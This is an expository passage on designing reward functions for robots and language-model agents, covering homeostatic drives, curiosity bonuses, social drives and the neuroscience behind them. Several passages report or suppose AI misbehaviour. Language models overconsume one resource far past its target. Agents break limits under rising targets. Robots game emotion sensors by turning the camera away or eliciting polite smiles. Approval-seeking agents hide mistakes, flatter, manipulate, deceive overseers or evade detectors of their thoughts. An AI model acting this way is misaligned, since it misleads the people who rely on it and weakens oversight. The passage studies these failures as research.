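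Both models usually managed one level well. With two independent levels, they often began competently and then drove one far above its target. In one trial, GPT-4o mini could have stopped consuming at any step by answering zero, but it raised its consumption of the second resource by five units per step, from 15 at step 31 to 35 at step 35. By step 99 it was consuming 325 units, and the level was 10,984 above its target of 100. For that step, the scoring rule gave it 325 points for consumption and subtracted 109,840 for the excess.

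Pihlakas and Kuriakose compare such behaviour to that of a runaway optimiser. But the regular increases better fit another of their explanations, which is that the model was continuing the pattern of its own recent answers. The task set no upper limit, so an agent trying to consume as much as possible would have had no reason to go up in steps of five.

A related test had no target levels. The model divided up to 10 units per step between two objectives with diminishing returns, and lost points if they became unbalanced. In one trial, Claude 3.5 Haiku put everything into the first objective from step 11 onward and finished with totals of 1,076 and 154. An explicit instruction to balance them improved the results but did not eliminate the failure. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, report that models usually did not recover once they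 began behaving this way. They suspect that training adds objectives together linearly, which can make neglecting one acceptable, but they have not tested this.

These results show that the failure can happen, but not how common it is, because the researchers found the patterns by reading logs and did not report failure rates. Both models also date from 2024. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026) introduces a newer benchmark for a related weakness. It tests whether language-model agents keep to limits as their performance targets rise over 30 periods of economic decisions. Some agents began to break rules they had previously followed, while others continued to comply.

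A designer who lets a language model choose a robot's goals can leave the set points to ordinary code. If the model chooses charging when the battery is full, the code can reject that goal. It can also send the robot to cool down when the motors approach their temperature limit, whatever goal the model has chosen.

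## Motivating exploration by curiosity and competence

A warehouse robot rewarded only for meeting its needs can stop acting once they are met, even if it has never seen half the building. When its needs return, it has to act again, but it only needs to visit places it already knows.

A newly installed robot has needs but does not know how to meet them. Suppose it must choose correctly among four directions ten times in a row to reach its charger. If it chooses at random, it will succeed about once in a million attempts, and until it does, it has no reason to prefer one corridor to another.

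Engineers deal with both problems by adding a reward for exploration, which the robot has to balance against its needs like any other drive. They usually call this *intrinsic motivation*, a term from psychology.

### What makes motivation intrinsic

In the 1950s, psychologists tried to fit exploration into Hull's theory by adding drives. Harry Harlow, who studied monkeys working on mechanical puzzles, proposed a drive to manipulate objects, and Kay Montgomery proposed a drive to explore. Robert White objected in 1959 that exploration, unlike hunger, isn't a response to a disturbance in the body. He argued that people are motivated to have an effect on their surroundings. Edward Deci and Richard Ryan later built a theory around competence and self-determination. They defined intrinsic motivation as doing something for its inherent satisfaction rather than for a separate outcome.

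Motivation is intrinsic when an activity is enjoyed for itself, but roboticists often take "intrinsic" to mean "internal". Oudeyer and Kaplan, in *How can we define intrinsic motivation?*, explain the difference using a child doing homework. A child who works to avoid punishment by parents has an external, extrinsic motive. A child who works to get a dream job has an internal motive, but it is still extrinsic because the homework is only a means. Only a child who enjoys the problems themselves is intrinsically motivated. By this standard, a robot's internal reward for charging its battery is extrinsic.

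A machine's "satisfaction" is hard to identify, so Oudeyer and Kaplan adapt a definition from the psychologist Daniel Berlyne. They call an activity intrinsically motivating if its interest depends on comparing pieces of information, such as what the agent expected and what it observed, regardless of what the information is about. A reward for surprising readings therefore works the same way for a camera as for a thermometer, while a reward for battery charge requires the designer to specify which reading measures it.

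### Formulas for curiosity and control

The simplest formula rewards novelty. When the robot observes an event $e$, it earns

$$r = C\,(1 - P(e))$$

where $P(e)$ is its estimate of how likely the event was and $C$ sets the size of the reward. With $C = 1$, an event with a probability of 1 per cent earns 0.99, and one with a probability of 90 per cent earns 0.10. This works when the robot can recognise an event as one it has seen before. With a camera, no two images are exactly alike, so the designer has to decide which ones count as the same.

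A robot that predicts what its sensors will register next can use its own error instead:

$$r = C\,\lVert \tilde e_{t+1} - e_{t+1} \rVert$$

Here $\tilde e_{t+1}$ is the prediction and $e_{t+1}$ is what happens. Unlike the temporal-difference error, which concerns reward, this error concerns sights and sounds. It is closer to the errors about neutral sounds that Costa and colleagues found in rats' dopamine signals.

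*Learning progress* rewards a fall in the error. The robot groups similar situations into regions and compares its average error in a region some time ago with its recent average there:

$$r = \langle E_{\text{earlier}} \rangle - \langle E_{\text{recent}} \rangle$$

Prediction errors must be compared within one region. Oudeyer and Kaplan describe a robot that tries to predict the movement of a leaf in the wind and then turns to a white wall. Its error drops sharply even though it has learned nothing. Jürgen Schmidhuber avoided this problem in 1991 by testing the predictor on the same situation immediately before and after an update. A related measure, *information gain*, rewards a fall in the robot's uncertainty. If a charger is equally likely to be in either of two bays, looking into one removes one bit of uncertainty.

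A robot can learn to predict exactly when a door will close without being able to open it. Other formulas therefore reward control. *Competence progress* applies the same subtraction to goals that the robot sets itself. If it tries to put a parcel on a mark and misses by 30 centimetres, then later by 20, it earns a reward of 10. *Empowerment* measures how much the robot's next $n$ actions can influence what its sensors register afterwards:

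$$r = \max_{p(a)} I(A_t, \dots, A_{t+n-1};\; S_{t+n})$$

Empowerment is the largest mutual information $I$ that any mix of actions can produce between the actions $A$ and the later sensor state $S$. If each action always has the same result, this is the logarithm of the number of different results the robot can produce. On an open floor, where four moves lead to four places, empowerment over one step is 2 bits. In a dead end, where one move works and the other three leave the robot where it is, it is 1 bit. With a flat battery it is 0, so rewarding empowerment also gives a robot a reason to stay charged. But the reward does not shrink as a place becomes familiar, so the robot may stay wherever it has the most options.

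### The noisy television

A screen showing random static defeats the simpler formulas. Suppose the robot can visit either the screen or an unfamiliar maze of shelves, and its prediction error starts at 1.0 in both:

| Visit | Error at the screen | Progress at the screen | Error in the maze | Progress in the maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | – | 1.0 | – |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

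Suppose a robot can visit a maze or a screen showing static. If it is rewarded for prediction error, it gets 1.0 at the screen on every visit because the static is unpredictable, while its reward in the maze shrinks as it learns the maze, so it ends up watching the static. If it is rewarded for learning progress, meaning the reduction in its prediction error, it gets 0 at the screen and 0.2 in the maze. Once it knows the maze, its reward there also falls to 0 and it moves on.

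Psychologists such as Berlyne observed that people prefer a moderate amount of novelty. A designer could copy this by giving the most reward for a prediction error of, say, 0.5. The static would then be less attractive, but a half-predictable screen would keep the error at 0.5 and give the agent the maximum reward forever. Oudeyer and Kaplan add that one threshold is unlikely to suit every kind of situation.

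Learning progress is also an imperfect signal because the robot has to estimate it from a limited number of attempts. Suppose the robot reaches a goal half the time by pure chance. The success rates of two batches of ten attempts will differ by 0.18 on average, even though the robot is not improving. If the system counts changes in either direction as progress, as some do to detect forgetting, it keeps rewarding the robot for this chance variation. Larger batches reduce the problem but make the robot slower to notice real progress.

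### Robots and video games

*A Comparative Study of Value Systems for Self-Motivated Exploration and Learning* (Merrick, 2010) compared four reward rules on a crab-like Lego robot. The robot had one motor for the legs on each side and sensors for motor position, acceleration and tilt. One rule rewarded novelty, one rewarded moderate novelty (which Merrick calls interest), and one rewarded situations in which the robot was still learning (competence). The fourth gave random rewards as a baseline. Merrick ran each rule five times, for 4,000 steps (about half an hour) per run.

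All three motivated robots spent significantly more time repeating cycles of movement, such as raising and lowering their legs, than the random robot did. The competence robot tended to practise each cycle in one long period, while the novelty and interest robots returned to the same cycles for several short periods. None learned to walk. A simpler robot, with a single motor driving all its legs, had learned to walk under a variant of the competence rule, so the difficulty seems to grow quickly with the number of parts to coordinate.

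One version of the interest rule did not penalise very familiar situations, and the robot using it never moved. Its starting posture always earned a tiny positive reward, while every untried posture had an initial value of zero. Merrick also found that rewarding novelty worked at least as well as rewarding interest, even with noisy sensors, and suggests that random readings recur too inconsistently for the robot to learn to seek them. A television is a worse distraction because it stays in one place, so the robot can return to it.

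Deep neural networks later allowed curiosity rewards to be used with camera images and video games. In 2017, Deepak Pathak and colleagues introduced the intrinsic curiosity module. *ExTra* (2026) summarises it as rewarding prediction error in a learned feature space. The agent predicts a compressed description of the next image rather than every pixel. It learns this description by working out which action led from one image to the next, so the description tends to leave out things the agent cannot affect, such as moving leaves. The agent learned to complete more than 30 per cent of the first level of Super Mario Bros. without any reward from the game. A television with a remote control would still be a problem, because the agent's own actions would change the picture.

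Yuri Burda and colleagues followed in 2018 with *random network distillation*. One neural network, with random settings that never change, converts each image into a list of numbers. A second network learns to reproduce those numbers, and its error serves as the agent's reward. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) explains that the error is high for new situations and falls as the second network learns. If a screen switches at random among twenty pictures, the second network can eventually learn all twenty and the reward fades, but a network that has to predict the next picture will keep failing. An endless supply of new pictures could still attract the agent. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which random play almost never scores, agents that combined this reward with the game's own points averaged about 8,000, compared with about 4,700 for a typical human player.

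### Curiosity rewards for language models

Developers often train language models to solve mathematical problems by rewarding correct final answers. The model may settle on one approach early and stop trying others. Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, added a curiosity bonus to this kind of training. The bonus is the average surprise of a response under the model's own probabilities:

$$B = -\frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(o_t \mid o_{<t}, q)$$

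Here $o_t$ is the $t$-th of $T$ fragments in the response, $q$ is the question, and $\pi$ is the probability the model gave that fragment. The bonus is 0.11 if every fragment had a probability of 0.9, and 0.69 if every fragment had a probability of 0.5. Dai and colleagues capped the bonus at a fraction of the ordinary reward, so an unusual wrong answer is still treated as wrong.

With a small model, Qwen3-4B, the bonus raised average accuracy on four sets of mathematical problems from 48.2 to 50.6 per cent when it was kept strong early in training and then removed abruptly. Reducing it gradually gave 48.7 or 49.7 per cent, depending on the schedule, and keeping it at full strength throughout gave no improvement. The gains were modest, amounting to less than one additional problem on each of the two hardest sets, which have 30 problems each. The bonus also helped the model stay more confident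 in its correct answers than in its wrong ones, a difference that disappeared during ordinary training.

Dai and colleagues also tried counting how often the model had used each kind of reasoning. They converted each response to a list of numbers and sorted the lists into cells, but most responses fell into the same or neighbouring cells. In another method, they trained several value predictors and rewarded the model where the predictors disagreed. With 16 predictors, this method raised average accuracy from 46.5 to 48.6 per cent. Disagreement has an advantage when outcomes are noisy, because predictors with enough data can all learn the same average, and so agree, even though none can predict the next outcome.

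*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, warns that incoherent output can inflate novelty scores based on individual words. Nonsense is improbable text, and a model can always generate more of it, much as a curious agent with a television remote can keep changing channels to see something new. Some newer methods score whole lines of reasoning instead. *ExTra*, for example, measures how far apart responses are in meaning. The survey found no shared benchmark for comparing these methods, so it is not clear which works best.

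Another method the survey describes, INTUITOR, uses the model's certainty about its own answer as the only reward, so it doesn't directly check whether the answer is right. Rewarding certainty is the opposite of rewarding novelty, but it still counts as intrinsic under Oudeyer and Kaplan's definition, which includes seeking the familiar. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) concludes that intrinsic rewards that don't use correct answers generally cannot beat rewards for correctness. They also tend to make models exploit the reward or produce less varied answers.

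### Agents that choose their own goals

An *autotelic* agent sets its own goals and decides which to practise. Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025), in *MAGELLAN*, built one from a language model that acts in Little-Zoo, a text-only world with a large number of goals. A second copy of the model learns to predict how likely the agent is to achieve each goal. Learning progress is the difference between its current prediction and the prediction of an older saved version:

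$$\text{progress}(g) = |C_{\text{now}}(g) - C_{\text{earlier}}(g)|$$

The agent scores its progress on a goal by how much its estimated chance of reaching that goal has changed in either direction, so a rise from 0.2 to 0.5 and a fall from 0.5 to 0.2 both score 0.3. It practises goals in proportion to this score, with some random choices. The estimates come from a language model, so success at one goal also changes the estimates for goals with similar meanings. Gaven and colleagues report that their agent mastered every goal, while earlier methods failed unless an expert had first sorted the goals into groups.

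A language model without such a mechanism may not choose goals that help it learn. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with 175 people in a game with six potions. On each of 144 turns, players chose a potion to brew and guessed its recipe. They then took an unannounced test on all the recipes. People gradually learned several recipes and then often rehearsed them in turn. On average, they succeeded in 40 per cent of their attempts during the game and scored 64 per cent on the test.

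GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B succeeded more often than people during the game but did worse on the test, because they had repeatedly brewed potions they already knew how to make. A learning-progress agent would do almost the opposite, since a solved recipe offers no further learning progress. Gemini 2.5 Pro, by contrast, had nearly perfect test scores, but its runs varied less than people did. Asking the models to reason step by step or to act like human participants changed little. All five models date from 2025 or earlier, and GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, but a later test with GPT-5.4 supported the same conclusions.

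More recent models have shown much more varied behaviour in a richer setting. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) left 13 agents running Claude Opus 4.7 on a simulated island for 30 hours each, with no assigned task. The island had hills, twelve blocks, a rock and a ring. The agents climbed, built towers, invented versions of bowling and basketball, and tested the island's physics. Six discovered that a block flies much higher if they throw it in mid-jump, an effect the island's designers did not know about.

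This exploration helped in a later test, which gave each agent an hour to put as many objects as possible on the island's highest point. Agents with 30 hours of experience averaged 10.3 objects, and new agents averaged 3.5. The model had not changed, so the difference came from the agents' written notes. When the researchers deleted every mention of one technique for making extra blocks, an agent that had averaged six towers built only two. But another note, which wrongly said that placing blocks was an unreliable way to stack them, had held an agent back, and it built taller towers after the researchers deleted the note.

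The agents on the island had no curiosity reward, and Cloos and colleagues do not identify what produced their behaviour. The agents' instructions described them as curious and easily bored, but removing this description in five further runs made no clear difference to the range of activities. The agents in those runs still had files for recording techniques, and a program still prompted them to continue whenever they stopped. Agents running GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 received the full description and did much less, so the choice of model seems to matter more than describing the agents as curious.

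### Curiosity in infants and animals

Infants grasp, throw and bite new objects without being rewarded for it. In 2012, Celeste Kidd and colleagues showed sequences of events to seven- and eight-month-olds and found that they were most likely to look away when the next event was very predictable or very surprising. Infants who seek learning progress would behave this way, since they learn little from what they already know or cannot yet understand. So would infants who simply prefer moderate surprise. Experimenters can distinguish the two explanations with a sequence that stays moderately surprising however long the infant watches. Infants who seek learning progress should lose interest once their predictions stop improving.

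Older children and adults provide stronger evidence. Laura Schulz and Elizabeth Bonawitz found in 2007 that preschoolers explored a toy more when what they had seen didn't make clear how it worked, as we would expect if gaining information were rewarding. Gaven and colleagues cite several experiments in which people chose freely among activities based on their own sense of progress. But the people in the potion game also kept practising recipes they had mastered. Improvement alone does not explain that, although practice might be worthwhile if they expected to forget. Curiosity also changes with age, so one fixed formula is unlikely to describe it over a whole lifetime.

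Edward Tolman's experiments on *latent learning* established that rats can learn the layout of a maze while exploring it without reward, but the experiments did not show why the rats explored. *Unrewarded Exploration in Large Language Models Reveals Latent Learning from Psychology* (2026) reports that language models similarly benefited from a period of exploration without reward.

Monkeys sometimes seek information that cannot improve their later predictions. In 2009, Ethan Bromberg-Martin and Okihide Hikosaka let thirsty monkeys choose whether to see a cue that revealed how much water they would get. The monkeys strongly preferred to know in advance, although the amount was random and their choice did not affect it. Each cue reduced their uncertainty about that trial, so a reward for information gain could explain the preference. A reward for learning progress could not explain it, because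 after thousands of trials the monkeys were no better at predicting the next amount.

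## Motivating an agent by other people's feelings and approval

A warehouse robot driven only by its needs and curiosity has no reason to help a worker who is struggling with a heavy crate. Its cameras register the worker's posture, but nothing in its reward function depends on how the worker feels. It might learn to help if the worker always plugged it in afterwards, but it would keep helping only as long as the worker kept doing so.

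Generalisation solves this only briefly. Suppose the robot has learned that cooling its own motors gives a reward of 9, and at first it expects the same from cooling another robot's motors. Cooling the other robot does nothing for its own needs, so the reward is 0, the prediction error is −9, and the expected reward soon falls. The robot will keep helping only if the other robot's state affects the reward itself.

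### Coupling one agent's drive to another's

The simplest way to make a robot respond to another agent's needs is to add that agent's drive to the robot's own. Yoshida and Man tried this with two simulated agents, modelled on capuchin monkeys that share food through a mesh. The Possessor has food, and the Partner cannot act. Each agent's energy is either high or low. If it is high, it has a 10 per cent chance of becoming low at each step, and it stays low until the agent eats. At each step, the Possessor either eats or passes food to the Partner. A run ends if either agent stays low for ten steps in a row.

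An agent's own drive is 0.05 when its energy is high and 3.00 when it is low. In some runs, the Possessor's reward depended on a combined drive:

$$D = D_{\text{possessor}} + w\,D_{\text{partner}}, \qquad w = 0.5$$

If both agents are low on energy, eating reduces the combined drive by about 2.9 and passing the food reduces it by about 1.5, so the Possessor does better to eat first. Once its own energy is high, passing food to a hungry Partner still reduces the drive by about 1.5. Eating again would reduce it by only about 0.3 on average, because it would prevent just a 10 per cent chance of running low.

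Possessors without the combined drive rarely passed food, even when they could observe the Partner's energy. Possessors with the combined drive kept both agents alive. Of these, the ones that could observe the Partner's energy passed food more selectively, when that energy was low, while the rest passed it often and indiscriminately.

Observation alone is bound to fail in this game because passing food never benefits the Possessor. Selfish agents had more reason to help in another environment, where both agents could move around a field and share food, and either could have an accident that left it immobile until the other fed it. An agent might therefore have gained by keeping its potential rescuer alive, but only agents with a combined drive learned to help. In one recorded example, such an agent fetched food for its immobile partner.

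In these experiments, the simulation gave the agents direct access to each other's energy levels. Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, also tested agents that had to infer them. Each agent displayed an "expression", a set of five numbers that a fixed neural network computed from its energy. The Possessor trained a decoder to recover its own energy from its own expression, then applied it to the Partner's expression. The agents lived on a short track, and the Possessor had to carry food from one end to the other. The table gives the average number of steps that both agents survived:

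| What the Possessor had | Trained decoder | Untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of the Partner's energy | 342 | 295 |
| Combined drive | 2,147 | 1,628 |
| Both | 2,812 | 1,182 |

Training clearly helped when the Possessor had both. With the combined drive alone, the results varied too much between runs to tell whether it helped. Yoshida and Man had not expected an untrained decoder to help, and they could not establish why it did.

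The decoder works because both agents' expressions depend on their energy in exactly the same way. A warehouse robot could not learn to read a worker's face this way, because it has no facial expressions that change with its battery level.

### A theory of sympathy and approval

Human faces and bodies are much more alike, and Steven Byrnes, a researcher at the Astera Institute, thinks the brain uses a similar method. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (Byrnes, 2024) divides the brain into a part that learns, including the cortex and striatum, and a part whose wiring evolution has specified, including the hypothalamus and brainstem. The second part produces the basic rewards but has no built-in way to interpret what the cortex has learned. The thought that a friend is upset is only a pattern of activity in the cortex, and the genome cannot specify in advance which pattern it will be.

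Byrnes proposes that the brain solves this problem in several steps:

1. Inborn detectors for faces, voices and human movement switch on a signal that means "another person". Through learning, the mere thought of someone comes to switch it on too.
2. While a person is paying attention to their own body, a predictor learns to link the cortex's representation of a feeling, such as stress, with the body's actual state.
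3. When the "another person" signal comes on, attention shifts away from the body for a fraction of a second. Any feeling represented in the cortex at that moment probably concerns the other person, so the predictor's output now indicates how that person seems to feel.
4. The hypothalamus and brainstem turn this output into reward. Whether the other person counts as a friend or an enemy determines whether their pleasure feels good or bad, and momentary arousal, which reflects how much seems to be at stake, determines how strongly.

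Byrnes is very confident about the inborn detectors and learned predictors, and fairly confident about the shift of attention. He describes the circuits that produce particular social drives as speculative and "oversimplified at best". Nobody has identified the neurons that would mark someone as a friend or an enemy. Byrnes cites experiments in which rats chose a path in a maze that helped a companion, or freed trapped rats only when they felt friendly towards them. But he acknowledges the simpler explanation that rats may just find another rat's happy squeaks rewarding.

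*Social drives 1* (2025), also by Byrnes, divides the resulting rewards into four kinds:

| | The other person's feelings in general | Their feelings while thinking about oneself |
|---|---|---|
| **Friend** | *Sympathy reward*: their happiness feels good and their suffering feels bad | *Approval reward*: being liked or admired feels good and being disliked feels bad |
| **Enemy** | *Schadenfreude reward*: their suffering feels good and their happiness feels bad | *Provocation reward*: picking a fight with them feels good |

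One circuit could produce both columns because the inborn detectors respond strongly to eye contact and to someone saying hello. At those moments the other person is usually thinking about you, so their feelings are likely to be about you too. Byrnes believes people also get a little approval reward from imagining how they would look to those they admire. This would explain why people take pride in following a norm when nobody is watching.

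A reader of *Social drives 1* objected that people can admire a competitor or feel compassion for an injured enemy soldier. Byrnes suggested, in answer to a similar objection, that the same person can seem like a friend or an enemy depending on which of their qualities we think about, and that the impression can switch quickly. He may be right, but this makes the theory hard to test by observing behaviour, since a quick enough switch could explain almost any reaction.

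### Social contact as a bodily need

Neuroscientists have found a circuit for a simpler social drive, the need for company. In *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis*, Liu, Rahman and colleagues (2025) separated female mice from their cagemates for up to five days. The longer a mouse had been alone, the more contact it sought when it returned. After five days alone, an hour together was enough to satisfy this need.

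One group of neurons in the medial preoptic nucleus, part of the hypothalamus, was active while a mouse was alone and inactive when it had company. A second group did the opposite and connected directly to the first, probably inhibiting it. When the experimenters activated the first group in mice that had company, the mice sought more contact. Mice also avoided a chamber where these neurons were activated, which suggests that the activity is unpleasant, as Hull's theory requires. Activating the second group made isolated mice seek less contact, and mice preferred a chamber where that group was activated. Switching the second group off did not make mice seek more contact, so other mechanisms may also produce social satiety.

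The need for company also interacts with hunger. Stimulating the isolation neurons' connections to a brain area that controls appetite made mice eat less. *Balancing acts* (Korotkova, 2026) reviews circuits in the lateral hypothalamus that also help coordinate feeding, anxiety and social contact. But the comparison with hunger has limits. Prolonged isolation may eventually make company unpleasant, as another review, *Dynamic influences on the neural encoding of social valence*, discusses.

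The mice detected company mainly by touch. Those that could hear and smell their siblings through a perforated divider, but not touch them, sought as much contact afterwards as mice that had been completely alone. Running 30 times through a tunnel lined with soft cloth reduced an isolated mouse's need for contact, while running through an unlined tunnel did not. The cloth also reduced activity in more than 90 per cent of the isolation neurons that Liu and colleagues recorded.

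Byrnes had guessed that the signal for "another person" might come from the same part of the hypothalamus, but he attributes loneliness to a separate circuit. The findings support an inborn drive for contact, but they don't support the idea that the brain turns other animals' feelings into reward. A robot with only a contact drive would follow workers around whether or not they wanted company.

### A reward from faces and voices

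A robot that works with people could estimate their feelings from how they look and sound. Kingsford (2022), in *A General, Evolution-Inspired Reward Function for Social Robotics*, combined existing programs that recognise emotions into a reward:

$$r = k_{\text{face}}\,\mathbf{w}_{\text{face}} \cdot \mathbf{x}_{\text{face}} + k_{\text{voice}}\,\mathbf{w}_{\text{voice}} \cdot \mathbf{x}_{\text{voice}}$$

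Each $\mathbf{x}$ lists how strongly the programs detect emotions such as happiness, anger and fear, and each $\mathbf{w}$ gives the weights of those emotions. The two values of $k$ set the relative importance of faces and voices. The system also rewards the robot when people are present. Kingsford limited the system to cues that humans seem to recognise from birth or very early in life, because more complex expressions vary between cultures.

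Kingsford tested the reward on 437 ten-second clips from YouTube videos such as interviews, debates and scenes of crying. People labelled each clip with how much a robot should be rewarded for causing the scene. The computed rewards correlated with these labels at 0.49, which means they accounted for about a quarter of the variation. The face program identified 69 per cent of expressions correctly, while the voice programs were right at most about a third of the time on unfamiliar speakers. The system often mistook energetic but neutral scenes, such as a comedian's aggressive delivery, for anger or fear.

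Kingsford did not train a robot with this reward, and pandemic restrictions prevented tests of how people reacted to a robot. The clips show that the system can distinguish many good scenes from bad ones when nobody is trying to influence its score. A robot trained on the reward would learn to influence the score, and could find ways to raise it without making anyone happier.

### Pleasing the sensor

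Kingsford warns that such a robot might learn to surprise people constantly or provoke nervous laughter. Similarly, the cloth tunnel partly satisfies a mouse's need for company without another mouse. Better emotion recognition would help, but people also smile out of politeness, so a robot could earn reward by eliciting polite smiles even if the system identified every smile correctly.

A robot can also avoid an unpleasant signal by looking away. Suppose its combined drive includes a worker's drive at a weight of 0.5, and the worker's distress produces a drive of 16. Relieving the distress completely earns a reward of 8. If the software sets the needs of people out of view to zero, turning the camera away also earns 8 and takes less effort. The designer can prevent this by making the robot keep its last estimate of the worker's distress until it has new evidence. In Byrnes's theory, learned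 predictors do something similar in people, so a friend's suffering remains unpleasant even when the friend is far away.

*Social drives 1* describes how people still avoid sympathy by turning their attention elsewhere, persuading themselves that the sufferer is fine, or coming to see the sufferer as unimportant or as an enemy. Byrnes thinks approval reward partly counteracts this, because people feel good when they imagine others admiring their compassion.

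Rewarding relief can also encourage a robot to cause the distress it later relieves. A combined drive discourages this because the robot loses reward when distress rises, just as homeostatic reward discourages detours away from a set point.

### Flattery and manipulation

Approval reward gives an agent a reason to hide its mistakes. If a robot crushes a parcel and tells the manager, the manager will disapprove, but if it hides the parcel at the bottom of a pile, the manager may remain pleased with it. Byrnes lists lying, sugar-coating bad news and competing for credit among the consequences of this drive in humans. Training language models on people's ratings creates a similar incentive.

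People can exploit these rewards too. A worker who pretends to be upset could get a sympathetic robot to carry parcels for them while others wait. Sympathy can also lead an agent to act against someone's wishes. One of Byrnes's examples is secretly putting antidepressants in an unhappy person's drink. Approval reward would discourage this if the agent considered what the person would think on finding out.

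### Whose feelings count

In Byrnes's theory, the same mechanism makes people feel compassion for friends and pleasure at the suffering of enemies. It can also make them indifferent to people they do not see as fully human, and concerned for things that cannot suffer, such as teddy bears.

An engineered agent's concern for others can have a narrower boundary. The Possessor's combined drive included only one Partner, so any third agent would have had a weight of zero. A fleet of warehouse robots coupled only to one another could cooperate well while ignoring the workers. Kingsford suggests adding up everyone's satisfaction, giving more weight to relieving misery than to making contented people happier, but someone still has to decide whom to include.

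### Social drives in a powerful agent

Byrnes thinks approval reward is a major reason most people do not pursue their goals ruthlessly. He expects powerful reinforcement-learning agents to lack anything like it unless designers deliberately build it in. One reader objected that a capable agent with approval reward might modify itself or deceive people to get more approval. Byrnes shares this concern. He does not claim that approval reward would make such an agent safe, but he knows of no proof that it could not.

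Byrnes distinguishes approval reward from a reward for observed good behaviour. If someone presses a reward button whenever they see a robot obey, the robot may learn only to be seen obeying. In people, approval reward also depends on their own thoughts, so secretly breaking a rule can feel bad even when discovery is very unlikely. He accepts that this effect may be small. To reproduce it, designers would have to detect the relevant thoughts inside the agent, and an agent under strong training pressure might learn to think in ways that the detector misses.

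Another proposal is to make the agent treat everyone as a friend, which would remove schadenfreude and provocation reward. Byrnes argues that such an agent could still oppose bullies out of sympathy for their victims. But an agent that understands other people's feelings by drawing on its own might not recognise spite if it has never felt it. Byrnes tentatively suggests that designers may need to include a little spite, perhaps only during training.

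Human drives also might not develop normally in a machine, because people acquire their social habits over many years, with human bodies and among other humans. Byrnes agrees that this is a serious technical difficulty and says researchers do not yet know how to write such a reward function.

In Byrnes's theory, people respond more strongly to someone's feelings when that person can affect their lives. An agent built the same way would care less about people as it became less dependent on them. Designers could instead fix the weight the agent gives to people's feelings, but they would then have to choose that weight and prevent the agent from changing it.

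## Writing, evolving or learning the reward function

The designer of a robot's reward function has to choose the weight it gives to people's feelings, the set points, the shape of the drive and the size of any curiosity bonus. Designers can set these by hand or have a program search for a reward function that works well. They can also leave reward out and let selection act directly on behaviour.

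### The brain's hardwired part

Byrnes bases his theory of social drives on a division of the brain into a *Learning Subsystem*, which includes the cortex, and a hardwired *Steering Subsystem*, which includes the hypothalamus. In *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety*, revised in 2026, he estimates that the Learning Subsystem makes up more than 90 per cent of the human brain by volume. He says this part "learns from scratch", meaning that its learning algorithms are inborn but its output is useless until it has learned something. The Steering Subsystem works from birth and steers the Learning Subsystem by sending it rewards and other training signals. A squirrel and a person may learn in similar ways, but the squirrel's brainstem rewards burying nuts and the person's rewards social status.

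Byrnes compares the hardwired part to the "business logic" in tax software, the long list of specific rules about which form to attach in which state. The genome's rules might include one that triggers goosebumps when the animal is cold, or one that rewards the cortex for finding food when the animal is undernourished.

These rules need their own sensory detectors. Mice run from a dark shape expanding overhead, since it may be a bird. The genome cannot specify in advance which neurons in the cortex will represent such a shape, just as it cannot for the thought of an upset friend, so a hardwired visual area in the brainstem detects the shape instead. Similarly, robot designers can connect reward to a battery gauge, but they do not know in advance which units of a neural network will come to represent a worker in trouble.

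### Evidence from cell types

*Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026) supports this division with recent atlases of the mouse brain, which classify cells by the genes they use. The cortex and cerebellum have the most neurons, but the hypothalamus, brainstem and other deep structures have the most types of neuron. Different areas of the cortex contain largely the same types. As the number of neurons increases, the number of types rises steeply in the steering areas but only slightly in the learning areas. Chen and Macosko argue that a general learning algorithm needs many copies of the same parts, while each inborn rule needs its own circuit.

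The theory predicts this pattern, but other explanations could account for it. Many cells in the deep structures control breathing or swallowing rather than reward, and the variety of cell types there does not show that the cortex starts without useful connections. Chen and Macosko credit Byrnes with inspiring their two-part division, so they did not arrive at it independently. A sympathetic essay in the magazine Asterisk calls the theory "far from validated in its details".

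### What neuroscientists dispute

Some critics doubt that the cortex learns from scratch. Neurons in the visual cortex respond to edges at particular angles even in animals whose eyelids have been closed since before they could see. One reply is that the cortex could learn from waves of activity that the retina produces before the eyes open. Blocking these waves does disrupt the visual cortex. But if the brain is wiring itself and learning at the same time, it is hard to say when learning from scratch begins.

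Critics also doubt that an animal has time to learn so much without a head start. The theory allows one kind of head start, the design of the learning algorithm. For example, an image-recognition network can be designed to look for local patterns even though all its connection strengths start out random.

Neuroscientists also disagree about whether the brain does reinforcement learning at all. In a discussion below the 2025 essay *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, Byrnes says much of this dispute is about how broadly to define "reinforcement learning".

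The division also resembles the discredited "triune brain" theory, in which newer layers of the brain sit on top of a reptilian core. Byrnes replies, as do Chen and Macosko, that both parts are ancient and that even fruit flies have a learning centre. The steering part can also change during life. Puberty, body fat and social dominance alter the strength of drives, which Chen and Macosko compare to updating a variable in a program.

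### A field of reward function design

An engineer can separate the learner from the reward function, whether or not they are separate in the brain. If a programmer swaps the rewards for winning and losing a board game, the same algorithm will become expert at losing. Byrnes complains that researchers have concentrated on the learner, and says a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning will probably devote a few paragraphs to what the reward should be and the rest to how to maximise it.

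Byrnes sorts possible drives into three groups. Some, such as curiosity, may be necessary for an agent to become intelligent, at least early in training. Others, such as compassion and guilt, are part of human nature but not necessary for intelligence, since some highly capable people seem to lack them. The third group contains drives that no animal has, such as increasing a bank balance. He expects developers to build drives in the first group because their agents will not work without them, and drives in the third because they are easy to write. He expects them to neglect compassion because nobody knows how the brain produces it.

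His argument assumes that the most capable future agents will learn mainly by reinforcement, as he thinks brains do. If language models keep improving by other means, the brain's reward function will be a less useful guide.

### How written rewards fail

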